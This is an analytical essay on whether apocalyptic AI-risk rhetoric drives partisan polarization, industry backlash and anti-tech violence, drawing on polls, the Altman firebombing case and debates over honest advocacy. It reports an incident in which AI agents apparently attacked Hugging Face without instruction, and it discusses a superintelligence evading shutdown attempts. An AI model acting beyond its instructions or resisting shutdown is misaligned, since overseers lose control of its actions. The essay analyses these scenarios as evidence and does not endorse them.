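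The new seven-point gap between the parties probably isn't due to chance alone. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample. Each party makes up roughly half the sample, so the margin is about 2.5 points for one party and about 3.6 for the gap. Seven points is well outside that margin, but the one-point gap in 2025 could easily be noise.

Concern changed mostly at the two ends of the political spectrum. It rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This pattern often appears when people have begun to take their opinions from their political side, since the most committed partisans tend to notice their side's cues first.

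The timing fits a reaction to Donald Trump better than a reaction to apocalyptic warnings. Concern among Democrats did not change from 2023 to 2024, then rose five points in each of the next two years, after Trump had returned to office and made faster AI development his policy. Republican concern is harder to explain this way, because it had already fallen four points by August 2024. Sampling error and growing familiarity with chatbots may each account for part of that early drop.

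The question is also a poor measure of how people respond to talk of extinction, since someone can be concerned about AI in daily life because her son uses a chatbot to write his homework. Other polls address the subject more directly, but most have not repeated their questions for long enough to show a trend.

An Associated Press-NORC survey, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken with The Economist from September 18 to 21. The Next Web (2026) gives figures from an earlier Pew survey on trust in regulation.

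| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control? | Most say yes | Most say yes | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Is AI developing too fast? | About 75% | About 50% | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Are the risks of AI very serious? | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs over 20 years? | 75% | 68% | Pew Research Center |
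| Do you have at least some trust in the US to regulate AI? (March 2025) | 36% | 54% | Pew, in The Next Web |

How divided Americans are depends heavily on the question. About 8 in 10 want the government to make sure AI stays under human control, including majorities in both parties. The parties divide sharply over whether AI is moving too fast, the question on which Trump has taken a side. The AP-NORC poll also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on economic growth and on competing with China. A Republican can want AI kept under control and still think a slowdown would help China.

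Trust in regulation depends even more on who is president. In March 2025, a question about whether the United States could regulate AI well was about a government that Trump led, and many Democrats would have doubted that it could regulate almost anything well. Later in his term, distrust was widespread. According to The Next Web, 67% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

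Comparing the United States with other countries would help, because people abroad could read the same warnings but didn't have Trump as president. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries than in the United States. The warnings alone are therefore unlikely to determine how concerned people are, but these figures don't show whether supporters of different parties abroad have divided over AI. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask the same question and compare the answers of Labour and Conservative voters in Britain, for example.

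### Bannon and Rice on the same list

The clearest sign of agreement among public figures is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

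The demand was far more drastic than the six-month pause the same institute had asked for in 2023, yet it attracted people who agree on almost nothing else. This is evidence against the idea that radical proposals about AI must split people along party lines. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about apocalyptic rhetoric, because the statement is short and fairly restrained. It lists extinction last, after worries such as lost jobs, lost freedom and national security, and it offers a clear way to prevent the harm. Bannon and Rice may also have signed for different reasons. The signatures show that a coalition is possible among people who chose to join one, but ordinary voters might still divide if a president told them to.

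### Organized opposition and its money

Political committees on both sides have spent heavily. Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These sums give an idea of the difference in scale between the two sides early in the election year, though they are not either side's total.

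Neither committee belongs to a party. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, and two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, lead its rival. The organized fight is mainly between groups of technology companies and investors who want different rules, so it can grow more bitter without dividing voters by party.

*To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites a report that some of the largest technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months and had nearly doubled their spending since 2020. These companies have many interests besides AI, so this spending can't all be counted as a reaction to predictions of doom.

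Stark warnings may still have helped the opposition, for example by giving Andreessen something to mock when he looked for allies. But an industry doesn't need such help to oppose costly rules. Coal companies fought regulators for decades, even though the regulators weren't predicting human extinction.

California's bill SB 1047, a rough test case, would have required safety testing of the most powerful AI models and made companies liable for some catastrophic harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say its supporters framed it in distinctly alarmist terms. A Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024, so the disagreement over it wasn't simply partisan.

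Bareis and his colleagues claim more broadly that public controversy about AI is "divided and polarized" in reaction to the emotional and drastic way people talk about existential risk. Their study can't support this claim, because they reviewed 81 academic papers to find the assumptions behind the forecasts and didn't measure how any audience responded. They also include Andreessen among the people whose political connections helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, although he has spent years attacking that agenda.

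### Two camps that want similar laws

Hostility is easiest to find between two camps of people who work on AI, both of which would like to restrain the companies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls them Ethics, which worries mainly about harms such as biased decisions and mistreated workers, and Alignment, which worries mainly that people will lose control of powerful AI. The paper presents these descriptions as stereotypes that shape the quarrel and doesn't endorse them.

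The quarrel became much more visible in March 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. Much of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted AI restrained. They said the letter focused too much on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

Some people in the Ethics camp say that Alignment grew from a corrupt ideology with roots in eugenics, that it "hijacks" the conversation, and that it helps companies recruit. People in the Alignment camp complain that critics call them fearmongers and pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments. They have dismissed some Ethics concerns as "pet issues" and compared working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. This looks a lot like the last step of the predicted mechanism, in which each side blames the other's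 refusal on bad character.

Apocalyptic language probably made this worse, because anyone who thinks everybody may die will regard almost every other problem as a distraction. But Bristow and colleagues note that the tension existed for years before the letter. The camps compete for money and come from different academic fields. They also disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and milder language would not settle that disagreement.

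Bristow and colleagues worry most about sorting, in which people divide into two camps with opposed sets of opinions. A person who fears both biased algorithms and rogue AI is a "surprising validator" who can help each camp understand the other. As these people join one camp or the other, members of each camp find it easier to stereotype their opponents. The camps have become hostile even though they support many of the same policies, including stronger regulation, so a poll about policy would not measure most of the conflict between them.

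### Violence

The most serious criticism of apocalyptic warnings is that they lead to attacks. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurting nobody. In the federal *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Villalobos alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10 and struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair at about 5 a.m. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

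Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document on him. One part of the document, titled "Your Last Warning", listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives and investors. The author wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". Another part discussed "our impending extinction". The last part was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

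In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). The judge ordered a mental health evaluation. Federal prosecutors had filed separate charges in April. The US attorney said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

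If the document is his, it is strong evidence that he believed AI would cause extinction and that he gave this as a reason for violence. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of rhetoric on him. A person could reach the same belief from a calm technical argument, and the document can't show whether gentler language would have made him less willing to attack. He could also have had both a mental health crisis and a political motive.

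People quickly assigned blame for the attack on Sam Altman's home. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published earlier that week, might have played a role, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the attacker had read it. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) had a headline calling the suspect an "AI doomer", a label that ties him to thousands of people who have never attacked anyone. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (Barr, 2026) mentions that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days later. It would be a mistake to assume that whoever fired had the same motive, or any view about AI.

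*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the most careful case for a connection between such rhetoric and violence. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, claims only that apocalyptic rhetoric "may be worsening" a real trend. She argues that people who expect the end of the world become more tolerant of risk and readier to support extreme actions, because ordinary moral rules seem not to apply in the last days. Her examples are the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, the Zizians, and Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for nearly 20 years to fight industrial society. She adds that before the attack, Moreno-Gama told a podcast's reporters that AI would probably lead to human extinction.

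Fear could plausibly lead to violence, since someone who thinks a handful of executives are about to kill everyone could easily persuade himself that killing them is self-defense. But her comparisons are loose. The Islamic State and the white supremacists welcome the collapse they describe, whereas people who warn about AI want to prevent one. Kaczynski began his bombing in the 1970s, long before today's warnings about AI. The people whose deaths have been linked to the Zizians include a landlord and a border agent, but no AI executives.

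Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anybody, so the belief explains little by itself. A small effect could still matter. For example, if ten million people heard a warning that raised each person's chance of committing an attack from one in a million to two in a million, the expected number of attackers would rise from 10 to 20. That would be a grave harm, but no ordinary survey could detect it.

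Abrams also uses "apocalyptic" very broadly. Her examples include Altman's mild warning to senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, which he aimed largely at people who warn about AI. If these all count as apocalyptic, a company could follow her advice only by saying almost nothing about the danger, yet she also insists that companies be open about it.

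Two weeks earlier, in her June essay, Abrams had given more weight to other causes. On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center. The note left on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" and did not mention extinction. Abrams attributed the trend to anger over such projects, fear of AI's effects on society, and technology executives' closeness to the government. She described a framework by the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that grievances become more dangerous when nobody seems responsible for the harm and technology changes faster than laws can respond.

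Her June essay is the more convincing of the two. It offers an explanation for the Indianapolis shooting, which a theory about talk of extinction can't do. It also suggests remedies that don't depend on controlling speech, such as pausing data centers while states study their effects. She also worries that police have started monitoring local opposition to data centers as a possible security threat. Treating peaceful opponents as suspects would confirm what many of them already think about the government.

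### How to tell rhetoric from its rivals

Factors other than rhetoric could also explain the backlash and polarization, and each explains some outcomes better than others. Company spending can explain much of the organized opposition but not public opinion, since the public has remained wary despite the spending. The president's position is consistent with the new party gap in Pew's figures. So is fear of job losses, since the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely moved. But the president may have caused part of that rise too, if Democrats came to expect worse from a technology he was promoting.

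Data centers have become an issue in the midterm elections, but Abrams calls opposition to them a rare point of bipartisan agreement, so they explain local anger better than partisan division. The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, after Pew's June survey, so it can't have caused the change Pew found, though it may have affected the September and October polls.

Many people hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Poll questions can't separate the film's influence on his answer from his concern about the trucks.

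An experiment could show how much of any party gap in reactions to AI warnings comes from apocalyptic storytelling and how much from the speaker's party. Every participant would read that AI has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, such as 10%, with the same evidence and the same proposed law. Half would read this as a plain estimate, and half as a story of approaching doom with villains and prophets. Within each half, the researchers would randomly attribute the article to a Republican, a Democrat or nobody in particular.

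Polarization would appear as a wider gap between the parties, which can happen without any change in average support. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans supported the law after the plain version, compared with 70% and 40% after the story, the gap would be 30 points instead of 10. Average support would be 55% in both cases if the parties were equally large, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the wording made no difference.

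To test for backlash as well, the researchers would have to show some participants an opponent's reply, then question everyone again several weeks later about the law and the people on the other side. The prediction fails if people who read the story are no more hostile or divided than those who read the plain estimate. Even then, reading one article differs from following three years of news. Newspapers in different cities could agree to publish one version or the other in randomly chosen weeks, which would be closer to real life, though readers would also hear about AI from other sources.

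Nobody can ethically run such an experiment on violence, and attacks are too rare for it to work. Researchers could instead collect every known threat or attack against AI companies and data centers, and compare the people responsible with peaceful activists who had read the same books and belonged to the same online groups. If the attackers had heard more fatalistic warnings than the activists, Abrams's argument would be stronger. If both groups had heard similar warnings and differed mainly in illness, isolation or earlier violence, the warnings would look less important.

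## If the danger may be real, should advocates avoid apocalyptic language?

In his 1997 article on the New Madrid earthquake prediction, O'Leary reasoned that if secular forecasts of catastrophe follow the same patterns as religious prophecy, the public may be bad at judging "any appeal to urgency in the face of disaster". People may panic over nothing, as many did over that prediction. But he warned that "we also run the risk of dismissing valid threats", because a sound warning may remind people of an old prophecy.

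Anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody has to worry that stark language may make listeners worse at judging the claim, or give them an excuse not to judge it. Neither effect is evidence about whether the claim is true.

### The same argument in two styles

A treasurer writes to the members of a small pension fund that it holds $30 million, takes in $6 million a year and pays out $9 million, so it will be empty in ten years. Her colleague tells the same members that the day of reckoning is near, that the signs have been plain for years to anyone willing to look, and that their savings will vanish within a decade. To check either claim, a member has to look up the same three figures. If both have forgotten that the fund earns interest on its $30 million, which would make the money last longer, they have made the same mistake, and the difference in tone neither caused it nor corrects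 it.

The argument about AI catastrophe can fail in two ways. One of its premises may be false, for example if researchers find a reliable way to give AI systems the right goals. Or the conclusion may not follow from the premises, since a system with reasons to resist shutdown may still be too weak to prevent it. A critic who points out that a warning has a villain, a deadline and a prophet hasn't shown that the argument fails in either way.

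Style still matters to the members of the fund. The colleague left out the figures, so they can't check his claim without asking somebody else. They can fairly complain about this, but they should ask for the figures rather than assume that the fund is sound.

### What do failed prophecies prove?

People have often predicted the end of the world, and it hasn't ended. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of this argument by Ryan Briggs, who pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, every prediction that gods would end the world has failed. The post also lists some common replies: modern arguments may be better, there may be particular reasons to fear AI, and the record of religious predictions may not be evidence about secular ones.

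The last reply doesn't work against *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 essay in Palladium, because nearly all the failed prophecies it describes are secular. After the First World War, many thinkers expected new weapons to destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, mass starvation, exhausted mines, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. Landau-Taylor thinks the public waits about 20 or 30 years for each catastrophe and then loses interest, without anyone announcing that it is no longer expected.

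In every case he finds the same bad step, from showing that a catastrophe is possible in principle to saying that it will happen soon. He thinks the belief that an AI catastrophe will happen soon rests on little more than experts' hunches, presented with impressive graphs. But he also says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

Some of his examples are weaker than they look. The prediction that a nuclear war would end civilization hasn't failed, because nobody has fought one. Smoke from oil fires and wildfires can cast doubt on particular models of nuclear winter, as he argues, but it can't show what a full-scale war would do. He credits industry with solving pollution, yet mentions that most wealthy countries made companies clean up during the 1970s. If a warning leads governments to remove a danger, people may mistake the warning for a false alarm decades later.

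Even so, the record is a good reason to start with a low estimate. Someone who knew only that a stranger was predicting the end of the world might give him one chance in 1,000 of being right. Evidence 50 times more likely to appear if the danger were real than if it weren't would raise that estimate to about 5%. I invented these figures to illustrate that a low starting estimate doesn't determine the final one. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how strong the evidence is.

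The record also has a gap. If a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any list of such forecasts will contain only failures, however dangerous the past was. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own survival. But the gap explains less of this record of failure than it might seem to, because most prophecies did not fail narrowly. On October 22, 1844, one of the predicted dates, nothing happened. And if people who foresaw the end had usually been right about the danger and wrong only about its extent, history should contain many disasters that killed half of humanity.

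Past prophets also relied on different kinds of evidence. Miller's mistake about the Book of Daniel gives us very little reason to doubt an argument based on the behavior of computer programs. Paul Ehrlich is a closer comparison, because he was a scientist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. In his essay for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Levy replies that Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts. Almost no experts in the 1970s predicted a new ice age either, although skeptics often say they did. Most scientific papers on the subject predicted warming.

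Levy also looks at whether people act on their predictions. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of respondents around the world said the apocalypse would come that December, but few seem to have visited their relatives or taken out loans they didn't expect to repay. He doubts that many Millerites made sacrifices either, since reports of them abandoning their businesses are few and largely anecdotal. This conflicts with Hill's claim that they sold their possessions and left their homes. Levy concludes that climate scientists, by contrast, aren't just enjoying a good story, because they show real anxiety and sometimes decide not to have children. He thinks it is too soon to say the same of the experts who fear AI.

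This is a test of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. Soares passes it because he isn't saving for retirement, but a farmer who sold his land to await the Second Coming would pass it too.

### Scoring the smaller predictions

A better test is to score predictions about events expected before the catastrophe. Speakers in the 1932 debate correctly expected another great war and the bombing of cities, but they were wrong that civilization would not survive. A forecaster can understand a weapon quite well and still badly underestimate people's ability to recover from it, so accurate early predictions do not prove that the catastrophe will follow.

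Climate scientists have a good record on predictions of this kind. In one comparison of 17 older climate models, all correctly projected warming and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers have a worse record. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported that most of them were disappointed with the field's progress over the previous 25 years, and an $850 million Japanese project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 having achieved little. These failures are a reason to doubt claims that powerful AI is close, but hardly a reason to think it would be safe. *AI 2027*'s forecasters have at least begun to score their predictions publicly.

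The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also evidence about an intermediate step. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to do it, so it supports the premise that AI systems can do serious things their makers did not intend, and it shows that many of them can do so together. People can call the attack the beginning of the end or one more scare without finding out what happened.

The attack doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm anybody, that they could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down, or that a cleverer swarm could kill everyone. Badly supervised software might attack a company even if the argument about extinction is wrong. If such an attack is twice as likely when that argument is sound as when it isn't, the person who gave the argument a 5% chance of being sound should now give it about 9.5%. She would learn more from whether the agents hid what they were doing and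 how they responded when people tried to stop them.

### Should people say what they believe?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who expects extinction should say so. Soares makes the case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) piece he wrote shortly before their book came out. He accuses many people who work on AI policy of cowardice in what they say, not in their tone. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

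Other people who take the danger seriously prefer milder language and smaller requests, such as rules requiring AI companies to be more open about their work. They hope to stay on good terms with academics, companies and officials, whose help they expect to need. Many of them also put the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 30%, so they would be misstating their opinion if they said everyone was going to die. Being candid therefore doesn't require everyone to sound like Yudkowsky. Each camp also thinks its honest opinion is the most persuasive thing to say, and that belief deserves some suspicion because it is so convenient.

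The two camps drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have succeeded if they had watered it down a little more, but Soares thought the drafters had been too timid. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz objected to regulation because it would help China, and that J.D. Vance objected because it would protect the big technology companies. He took this to mean that politicians hadn't understood the danger. He also thinks a mild bill sounds fishy, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

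Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. His own explanation also depends on describing the bill as little more than a reporting requirement, though it included safety tests and liability rules. Soares found the bill too timid, while Bareis and colleagues found it alarmist because it concerned catastrophic harms from models "not yet known to exist". The word "apocalyptic" doesn't help much in deciding between these views.

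Soares's best evidence that bluntness works is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. People with a slight personal connection to them were also mostly enthusiastic. But famous people they emailed without an introduction seldom answered, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had been willing to do so publicly when Soares wrote.

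This is reasonable evidence that a blunt message doesn't put off every serious reader, but much weaker evidence that it can get a law passed, since a legislator who agrees in private still has to vote in public. Soares's friend found the endorsements surprising but was still unsure whether a blunter bill would have done better in 2023. The experiments on AI messages don't settle the matter either, because they mostly measured opinions.

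Some of Soares's advice would worsen the problem O'Leary described. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the concern a fringe belief, but it fails as an argument that the danger is real, because the other person can cite LeCun as an expert who disagrees.

Frank warnings can also do harm if they are wrong. In *Enlightenment now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) writes that false alarms about catastrophe "can themselves be catastrophic". Fear of overpopulation, for example, helped governments justify sterilizing millions of people by force. But silence about a real danger could lead to far more deaths. The risk of a false alarm is therefore a reason to check a warning carefully before acting on it, not a reason to hide what one believes.

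### Should the conversation move to something else?

Bareis and colleagues want calmer language. They also want people to focus less on the worst AI could do and more on how companies and governments embed it in society, which would mean asking who owns the systems, what infrastructure they depend on and who profits from them.

Their proposal comes from a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024, they searched two large databases and found 233 publications, which they cut to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria. Many of the remaining papers compared AI with humans, gave dates or probabilities for a catastrophe, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Almost none discussed the money, politics and equipment AI depends on. Bareis and his colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries"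 than to plausible outcomes that policymakers must treat as a priority.

The omission is a weakness, and correcting it would help both sides. Companies can't train enormous models without chips, electricity and investors, so anyone who says superintelligence is coming soon ought to explain where these will come from. Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence should also study these resources, since the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would work by controlling chips.

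A paper that leaves out the supply of chips may still be right about what a superintelligence would do. The papers that rely on machine consciousness are easy to criticize because the usual argument doesn't require it, only a capable machine with the wrong goals. Bareis and his colleagues also examine words such as "existential" and "going rogue" for theatrical effect. The words can have that effect, but "existential" is also the plain name for a risk to humanity's existence, and a writer who believes in such a risk has few milder words for it. The review leaves out anything published after its search, and Bareis and his colleagues admit that their databases don't cover all scientific views.

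*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published before the review, offers the best reply. One of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause. The paper questions whether concern about extinction distracts politicians from current problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content around the time he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper accepts that the two concerns can sometimes compete. For example, removing prejudiced material from a system's training data may reduce a present harm but do nothing to prevent extinction.

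A more important reply is that even people who hope to avoid a catastrophe by correcting ordinary human failings, such as recklessness and poor regulation, need to study superintelligence. Nobody can correct every failing, so somebody has to think about the catastrophe to find out which ones might lead to it. An inspector who checks a theater's exits has to imagine a fire. Similarly, it is hard to know which facts about a data center's ownership matter without asking what could go wrong inside it. Like Yudkowsky, the paper adds that humanity might not get a second try.

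The two approaches are more compatible than either side's criticism of the other suggests. Research on how companies build and use AI can show who could prevent a disaster, but it can't replace an account of the disaster itself.

### Which changes are honest?

A comic story could misrepresent the beliefs of someone who thinks doom is likely. *The Long View* describes comedy as a story in which foolish or mistaken characters "stumble into a happy ending". A pessimist can't honestly tell the story of AI as if it will end that way. But O'Leary's comic apocalypse requires only that the future be open, and a pessimist can believe that.

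A pessimist has to be careful about where in the story people get to choose. Some skeptics think humans would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rejects this because a superintelligence would probably foresee such attempts and find ways around them. A pessimist who agrees can tell a comic story in which people recognize their mistake and decide not to build the machine, but she would mislead her audience if she added a last-minute rescue after it is built to cheer them up.

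Suppose an advocate thinks AI has a 72% chance of killing everyone without a treaty and an 18% chance with one, but that governments have only a 10% chance of agreeing to a treaty. Her overall estimate of the risk is then about 67%. She can truthfully say both that a treaty would reduce the danger by three-quarters and that everybody will probably die. The first statement gives listeners a reason to act, so she may reasonably begin with it. If somebody asks what she expects, she also has to say that everybody will probably die.

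Other changes of wording can be sorted in the same way.

| What she believes | How she might put it | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone | "If a company builds this with today's methods, we will die" | Yes, and it is more accurate than "we are all going to die" |
| The chance of catastrophe is about two in three | "About two in three, in my judgment" | Yes, provided that she doesn't present it as a measurement |
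| A treaty would help | "Ask your representative whether they would support a treaty" | Yes, even if she doubts that governments will agree |
| Catastrophe is likely | "Something could go wrong" | No, because most listeners will imagine a small chance |
| A company is hiding a danger it knows about | "The company has made a mistake" | No, and if she has good evidence, outrage is warranted |

The first three changes make a warning less fatalistic and easier to check. Probabilities need the most care because, as Bareis and his colleagues point out, numbers can make a guess look precise. An advocate who gives a probability should explain how she arrived at it and what would change her mind.

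Advocates therefore don't need to avoid the subject of extinction, or even the word. They can make their case without claiming to read the signs, professing certainty they don't have, or casting people as villains without evidence. Someone convinced that nothing can prevent the catastrophe cannot honestly offer a comic version, but she can still give her reasons in enough detail for others to check whether she is wrong.
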